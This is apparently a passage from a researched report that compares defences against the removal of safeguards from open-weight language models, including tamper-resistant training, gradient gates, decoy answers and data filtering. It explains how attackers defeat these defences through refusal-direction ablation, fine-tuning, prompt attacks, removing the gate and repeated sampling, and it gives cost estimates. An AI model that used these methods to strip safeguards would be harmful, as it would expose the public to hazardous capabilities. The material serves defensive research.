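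### Tests by other researchers

Such defences performed poorly in TamperBench, which searches for the best settings of each attack. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had published scored 0.76 for harmfulness under the worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without TAR. Even before the attacks, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 of the 27 lost percentage points to answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

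They then applied seven published defences, including their own version of TAR, to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings recommended for each defence. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama 3 and had no effect on the other two models. Two defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below what random guessing would achieve, and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. With the remaining four, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the Llama chat model and on Qwen3. One of those four, SDD, tries to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's answers, as does SEAM, which was not tested.

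Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, such as customers of a fine-tuning service who have to hide a few harmful examples among harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful text, and tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. A version of TAR cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. Tuning also reduced the loss of ordinary ability in five of six cases. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences left every harmfulness score at 0.82 or higher.

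The tuned defences might still help a hosting company, which can limit how its customers train a model.

### Attacks that involve no training

TAR prepares a model for a series of training steps, and SEAM makes the attacker's gradient updates damage the model's other abilities. Refusal-direction ablation involves no training steps or gradients. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defences against ablation and a simple prompt attack. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the requests. Ablation caused nearly all of the increase. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the prompt attack alone added at most 9 percentage points.

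Kuo and colleagues explain that the harmful knowledge is still in the model, so if a defence blocks only one way of removing refusals, people can still reach that knowledge by using another.

Their success rates favor the attacker because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions of a model answered it. But an attacker who kept only ten versions, chosen in a short trial, would still have achieved 85% of the full rate on average.

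TAR withstood ablation better than SEAM. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate was 26% to 62% against TAR and 73% to 96% against SEAM. But TAR also damaged the model more, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 68.0% without a defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Some of TAR's apparent protection may come from making the model less capable.

Kuo and colleagues then developed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates ablation during training as TAR simulates fine-tuning. At each step, the program finds a refusal direction in every layer and ablates the one whose removal makes harmful answers most probable. It then adjusts the original weights to minimise

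−γ₁ × log(E_harm) + γ₂ × E_refuse

where E_harm is the ablated model's error in predicting harmful answers and E_refuse is the intact model's error in predicting refusals. The minus sign means that training increases E_harm.

They summarise the benefit as a 10% to 20% cut in the success of ablation, the prompt attack and the two combined. The individual results against ablation alone are better, with cuts of 16 to 44 percentage points. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, and the last column gives the higher of the two rates.

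| Defence | After fine-tuning (%) | After ablation (%) | Attacker's better option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

ART cut the success rate of ablation by 34 points, but an attacker who switched to fine-tuning would lose only 22 points. TAR and ART together did best, but the attacker still got answers to two-thirds of the requests. SEAM was built to defeat fine-tuning attacks but barely reduced their success.

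ART can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A small Gemma 3 model refused none of them before ART and 11% after it. But when the same model already had TAR, adding ART lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%.

### How small changes in a test overturn a claim

Kuo and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, as evidence that defences of this kind break under simple variations of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that unreliable tests have already led to contested and overturned conclusions. They also mention a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

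TAR's results depend heavily on the test. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the worst result, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with TAR was more compliant after an attack than one given ordinary refusal training.

| Study | What it measured after the attack | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Harmful requests answered, average of five attacks | 72.5% | 63.9% |
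| Hossain and colleagues, published TAR model | Harmfulness score, worst attack | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Hossain and colleagues, their own version | Harmfulness score, average of malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kuo and colleagues | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | 56.0% | 91.2% |

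These studies used different models, requests and judges, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last study also proposes a rival defence, and researchers have less reason to tune someone else's method carefully than their own. Results can differ even within one paper. Kuo and colleagues report that ablation succeeded against TAR on 26% of requests in one experiment and 83% in another, using the same original model and the same collection of requests. The set-ups probably differed, but a developer who saw only the lower figure would think TAR much more effective against ablation than one who saw only the higher figure.

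An average over many attacks can also hide a failure. After the biology attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% on average, up from 28.1%. Every attack could have recovered a little knowledge, but the average would be nearly the same, at 34.6%, if 22 of the 26 attacks recovered nothing and four restored the full 70.5%. An attacker would need only one of those four. Tamirisa and colleagues also published the result of each attack and found that TAR resisted nearly all of them.

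Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, uses a stricter procedure, based partly on work by Qi and colleagues. He designs each attack on the defended model instead of reusing one designed for the original. He evaluates the defence only after the attack has reduced refusals to 20% or less and left the model able to write coherent, harmful answers. If the attack fails to do this, he looks for a stronger one and doesn't count the failure as evidence that the defence works.

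### Longer simulated attacks

TAR runs new simulated attacks for every update of the model, so long attacks quickly become too expensive. PATCHER, the rival defence in the study of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reuses them. It runs one longer attack, of 300 steps in the main experiment, and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, it adds the same δ to the current weights and minimises

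α × E_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × E_safe(θ)

where E_safe is the error in predicting safe replies to harmful requests. The first term keeps the attacked model safe and the second keeps the released one safe. After 1,000 updates the program simulates a new attack, and it repeats the cycle 15 times. Setting α to 1 gave the strongest protection but sometimes made the model incoherent, so the main experiments used 0.5.

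The paper gives a mathematical reason for simulating longer attacks. Suppose the real attacker trains for T steps of size η and the defender simulates S steps, with S no greater than T. Under certain assumptions, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most

η × [A × T + B × (T − S)] + smaller terms

where A and B depend on the model and the data. Raising S towards T removes the second part. The first part grows with T whatever the defender does, so long attacks stay harder to prepare for.

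PATCHER cut the share of harmful requests the model answered after fine-tuning from 56.0% to 18.2% on one collection, from 38.8% to 18.1% on another and from 58.6% to 26.5% on a third. The model could still learn school mathematics about as well as before. PATCHER also protected against prompt attacks, lowering the success rate of one kind from 53.5% to 15.0%. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training. Running the attack and defence in parallel on more hardware reduced PATCHER's training time to 1.55 hours.

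The defence depends on the real attack resembling the simulated one. When the attacker's examples came from a different source, the first result was only 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary refusal training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulating more than 300 steps brought little benefit. In the default test, four-fifths of the attacker's examples were harmless mathematics problems, which someone with a private copy has no reason to include. Since δ always comes from simulated fine-tuning, the objective does not train the model to resist refusal-direction ablation.

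### Weights that the attacker can't change

Another approach leaves most of the weights open to training but locks a small part that protects the rest. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate after the last layer that prevents the model from learning anything from harmful examples.

Let h be the activations that reach the gate, written as a row of numbers, and W a fixed table of numbers. The gate has two parts. The first multiplies h by the single number s = h W hᵀ, and the second reverses this, so the model's answers stay the same:

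y = s × h, then h = y × (y W yᵀ)^(−1/3)

The reversal works because y W yᵀ equals s³. During training, every correction that passes back through the first part contains the factor hW. The developer chooses W so that hW is almost zero for a set of known harmful examples, which makes corrections from those examples vanish before they reach the earlier layers. If hW were exactly zero, s would also be zero and the reversal could not recover h, so the practical version instead blocks all corrections when the ratio |hW|/|h| falls below a threshold.

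Huang and colleagues tested two models on three collections of harmful examples. Without a defence, the models answered between 21.5% and 78% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. With the gate, they answered between 1% and 7%, the same share as before the attack. But on the hardest collection, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless training examples for one model and 31% for the other, which would make it harder to adapt the models for legitimate work.

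The assumptions about the attacker strongly favour the defence. The attacker trains on about 100 harmful examples that the developer already holds, and does not delete, bypass or replace the gate. Unfamiliar kinds of harmful examples can get through the gate and, if they cause large enough changes, break it. Deletion is a more serious problem because the gate's two parts cancel out when the model answers a question, so removing both would leave a model that works as before. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the gate with neighbouring calculations so that removing it would require reconstruction or retraining, but they discuss this only in theory. Blocking gradients also does not prevent ablation, which doesn't use them.

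If such a lock could be made to work, the model would no longer be fully open-weight in the sense used here, because users could not alter all of it. The lock might suit a company that distributes its model inside protected hardware.

### Answers that are wrong once the model is altered

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trains the model so that after ablation it gives fluent, confident answers that contain a critical mistake. In the cost formula, the compliance rate p stays high and the share of useful answers q falls.

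The training has to tie the false answers to the altered state alone. Its first stage minimises

L_decoy(ablated model) + L_refuse(released model) + 2 × L_KL(released model)

L_decoy is the error in predicting prepared false answers while the program simulates ablation. L_refuse preserves the original refusals, and L_KL keeps the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original's. In the second stage, the program repeatedly ablates the current model, samples 16 answers to each request and has a judge model sort them. The program then trains the ablated model to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

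Russinovich showed that training can tie a model's behaviour to ablation by teaching a model to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the model was trained under simulated ablation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% after real ablation. When the intact model was trained, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of replies before ablation and 0.14% after.

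He applied the full method to eight models from five families and tested them on hazardous chemistry and biology requests that they had not been trained on. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for ablated models without the defence. Only 20% of answers from the eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, contained such a flaw.

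The defence worked best on Qwen3 14B, where it raised the share of fatally flawed answers from about 19% to 90%. Suppose that checking an answer costs $5, as in the earlier example, and that every answer without a fatal flaw is useful. Checking then costs about $6 per useful answer without the defence and about $50 with it.

Tests that count only compliance would not detect this. Russinovich notes that a compliance judge rates attacks on his defended models as almost 100% successful.

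An attacker can recover some of the correct information by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. With 64 answers per question, this rebuilt a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3 14B, 25% on Gemma 4 31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. Each figure rests on only 24 requests, so the Qwen3 14B result represents two successes and has a 95% interval from zero to about 21%. On Qwen3.5 27B, the defence offers little protection against a persistent attacker. The difference seems to depend on whether the model's mistakes vary between answers. If they do, the correct value can stand out because it repeats. If the model keeps making the same mistake, it can mislead the attacker even after many tries.

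Outside information helps the attacker more. When Russinovich fine-tuned the ablated Qwen3 14B on unverified answers from another model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. *Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker has no independent source of correct answers, an assumption that best fits a novice. It also assumes that the developer has never published an undefended version of the same model, because an attacker could use that version instead. The method can therefore protect only new models.

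A prompt attack doesn't trigger the false answers, because it leaves the weights unchanged. On the defended Qwen3 14B, a set of prompt attacks got past nearly all refusals, and 18.6% of the resulting answers were fatally flawed, about the same as the 20.0% for the original model. The false answers therefore raise an attacker's costs only if the released model also resists prompt attacks.

The defended models kept most of their ordinary ability. None lost more than 2 points on a test of school mathematics, and their refusal rates before alteration stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals'. The side effects were larger on harmless questions about laboratory protocols. Before alteration, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to these questions about 5 percentage points more often than the original model.

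A wrong answer about a dangerous procedure can still be unsafe. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might make the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the answers that undefended models got wrong on their own. People who mean no harm would also receive confident, unmarked falsehoods if they downloaded an altered copy for security research or without knowing its history. Russinovich therefore says developers should use the method only if they disclose it and people can trace where a copy came from.

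## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model trained to give false answers after ablation still contains the correct ones, and a persistent attacker can sometimes recover them. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training. If it works, the model never learns the correct answers, so removing its refusals cannot reveal them.

By the cost formula, an attacker gains little from removing refusals if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. If removing them raises the compliance rate, p, from 0.02 to 0.9, the share of requests that bring a useful answer rises from about 2% to 81% for a model that knows the subject well (q = 0.9), but only from 0.02% to 0.9% for a model with a q of 0.01. If each check costs $5, the attacker would spend $500 on checking for each useful answer from the second model, compared with $5.56 for the first.

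To do better, the attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more material than removing refusals. A small set of examples can stop the model from refusing on many subjects, because it only has to lose one habit. But a text about one microbe teaches a model little about another, so the attacker needs correct text on the whole subject and some way to tell whether the model has learned it.

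### How a developer filters training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. They filtered the text to keep models from learning things that are harmless in themselves but closely related to biological weapons, and measured this knowledge with the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

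The first step is to classify the documents. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and software searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then sort the rest by meaning, since a page can mention pathogens without containing dangerous information.

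The second step is to remove the flagged documents. The stricter of two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough suspicious terms. That was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. The milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% there, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the suspicious documents. A developer has to choose between losing harmless science and leaving in pages that could teach the model dangerous knowledge.

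The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The filtering ran on 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 an hour per processor. That is a modest expense for a company that trains large models, but the company has to choose which subjects to filter out before training starts, because adding one later means training the model again.

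In the third step, the developer trains the model on the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens. They repeated some documents for the filtered models to reach that total, so that any difference in knowledge wouldn't be due to shorter training.

The last step is to test the model on the forbidden subject and on related ones. A model that also could not answer questions on school biology would pass a safety test, but few people would want to use it. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately from 53 other subjects, and added tests of common sense and reading. They found no overall loss in performance outside biology.

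Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much a model knows about the forbidden subject. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50%. A score like that could come almost entirely from test-taking tricks. They made two stricter versions of the test. The first drops every question that three other models could answer without reading it. In the second, the model never sees the options together, and the software compares how probable the model finds each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

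O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, subtle in one set and blatant in the other, and mixed the rewritten documents into the final stage of training. Adding them didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

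### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Before any attack, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining.

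Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, though it might weaken the model's refusals that way.

In one exception, an attack on the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The attack failed when the models couldn't compare the answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues think it may have taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

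By the rule of thumb for training, the fine-tuning attack took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) = 1.3 × 10^19 operations.

The rented processor assumed earlier would finish in under nine hours, for $26. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 if that is the time for one attack. The computing is cheap by either figure. They admit that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for very little money.

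They argue that good training text may be the real barrier. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and its document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, so they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If the text cost $50,000, that would be 500 times the cost of the computing.

The price for an attacker could be lower or higher than $200,000. That sum covered three subjects and included the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But the documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which is harder to find and verify. O'Brien and colleagues don't establish how the effort spent on such a collection relates to how well it works.

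If they are right, filtering protects best against novices, who don't know which documents are correct or what is missing from them. Experts do know, but they need the model less. However, one expert can retrain the model and share it with any number of novices, as with altered refusals. Other models may also supply some of the missing material, as one did in Russinovich's test of false answers. Filtering a model therefore protects the public less while equally capable unfiltered models are available.

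### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous passages often sit inside harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous passage or discard the harmless text with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. As an example of a model learning from scattered fragments, they cite the older model GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases in English pages.

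The milder of the two versions tested keeps the unwanted tokens in the training text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

The tokens must first be labelled, which Rathi and Radford did with published interpretability tools. They selected 600 features with a medical meaning from a Gemma Scope autoencoder. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule picks up whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of its labels.

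Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to filter out because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. With the stricter version of the filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not fall. Its output still contained medical words but rarely used them correctly, and another example of filtered output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

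They express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio in such experiments, that model would take about 11 days to train on the rented processor. With token removal, it would then handle medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for a little over two minutes. The 7,000-fold figure is rough because it extends the trend well below the smallest model trained, which used about 1/870 of the largest model's computing at the same ratio.

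A slowdown of 7,000 describes how little the released model knows, not how much more computing an attacker needs to teach it. A filtered model can learn medicine much faster than a model that starts from nothing, because it has already learned grammar, general science and how to answer questions. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the one with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one that had gone through unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered model.

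A model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject even after knowledge of that subject has been filtered out, but the result depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They argue that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The model with token removal was worse at telling one forbidden subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease.

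Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained with it. They suspect that a model can be abusive, or try to help with a crime, without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a developer can remove.

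### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filtered model may still learn some of the forbidden subject from the documents that remain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed documents as examples of what the model should be bad at. They too chose medicine as the forbidden subject, and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

Their program first ranks the training documents by medical content and removes the most medical ones, up to 20% of all tokens. It then trains on the rest as usual, except that after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

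ordinary step: θ → θ − η × (gradient of the error on kept text)

suppression step: θ → θ + c × η × (gradient of the error on medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, η is the step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5, or 3 for the largest model. Raising the error this way is a crude method that tends to damage a finished model's other abilities. They suggest that it works better during pretraining because the ordinary steps keep rebuilding whatever else it disturbs. It also beat the six more elaborate methods they compared it with.

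The program that adjusts the weights keeps running averages of past gradients, and the two kinds of training step need separate averages. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for both, the suppression looked stronger, but the change also ruined the model's knowledge of biology. Nearly all of the extra damage to its medical knowledge then disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

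To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER divided by filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
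| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

How little a model knows at release doesn't reliably predict how much text it needs to catch up. Before the attack, the largest model that had gone through unlearning did worse on medical questions than the largest DETER model, but it caught up after one-fourteenth as much text.

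The absolute cost is tiny despite the impressive 20-fold ratio. Fine-tuning a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or 32 seconds on the rented processor, compared with a second and a half without the suppression. DETER therefore adds about half a minute of computing, for which the attacker pays less than three cents. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these budgets small and note that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

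The increase with model size in the last column is also less encouraging than it looks. The models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The DETER models needed between 0.010% and 0.017% of that amount at every size, with no upward trend. The ratio grew largely because the share needed after filtering alone fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

For a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 1.5 billion tokens and about $1,300 of computing if the attack still took 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining. Nobody knows whether that share would hold at that size. Finding the text would be the harder part, because the attack in *Deep Ignorance* made two passes through a collection roughly a tenth as large.

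The two studies measured different things, which can explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Models with filtered training data resisted 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study but gave way after 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a model can close much of that gap by learning the style and vocabulary of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, the largest DETER model still did worse than the filtered one after about 16 million tokens, long after both had caught up on predicting text. But by then it was no better protected than the model with token filtering.

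Medicine in a small model is a convenient but imperfect proxy for dangerous knowledge. An attacker can find plenty of medical text to train on, whereas good text on biological weapons is scarce, so these results could be too pessimistic about filtering. They could also be too optimistic, because an unfiltered model with 1 billion parameters knows little medicine, so a filtered model can easily catch up. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results depend on chance.

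### Knowledge that the attacker supplies with the question

An attacker can give a model knowledge without training it, by pasting a document into a request or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they could read the abstract that contained the answer.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes text on the subject as well as with what it remembers. Models with both defences mostly failed to use the abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the text, none of the defences worked.

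How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine returns the dangerous information, a person could read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. This argument is strongest for a single fact on one page and weaker when the answer is scattered across dozens of technical papers, because a capable model can combine and explain material that a novice would not understand.

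To find the worst case, a developer has to test a filtered model with search turned on. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss in biology included access to a web browser.

The same weakness can be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database instead of in the model, and give access only to customers it trusts. Nobody can impose that restriction on someone who runs the weights independently and builds their own database.

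### Skills that come back with general ability

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a developer leaving dangerous data out of a leading open-weight model's training and publishing the effect. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, most of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at attacking software as this training increased.

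According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before making the release version but kept the general programming tasks. It then compared that version with one trained with both included, using an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

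| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would make little difference to an attacker with many targets, who would need about 12% more tasks per success than with the unfiltered version.

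Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it is closer to the skills that developers want. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, predicting what it will do and trying things until one works, and a model learns all of this from ordinary programming. Facts about a particular microbe don't follow from general biology in the same way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, for example, that Zhipu improved its previous model's programming by fine-tuning alone, and that the new model became so good at exploiting software flaws that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights to run safety tests.

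However, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an imperfect test of data filtering. Moonshot built it from the finished Kimi K3, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The 81% could reflect that knowledge, general programming skill or both, and telling them apart would require a model pretrained on filtered data.

Kimi K3 may have been an accidental example of this approach. In the joint British and American test, it scored 32% on a set of exploit tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it fully succeeded on none of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, TechInformed reports. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data contained little such material. This is conjecture based on an accusation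 by the US government's science adviser. If it is right, the gap closed quickly, since the next round of training nearly tripled the model's score on Moonshot's own test.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in October 2026. It didn't claim to have made the model harmless. Maier adds that Moonshot ranks the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard rises as competitors' models improve, so it would permit a stronger release every few months. It also gives little protection if a rival is less careful. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same in-house test, as Constantin reports, and an attacker who wants the best hacking model can choose that one.

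Moonshot's figures come from its own test, but few developers have published any comparison of the same model with and without the dangerous data, and Maier suggests that others should. The comparison would be more useful to defenders if it also included fine-tuning. Moonshot measured how much skill the released model lost through the removal, but not how much training text it would take to regain those 9.5 points.
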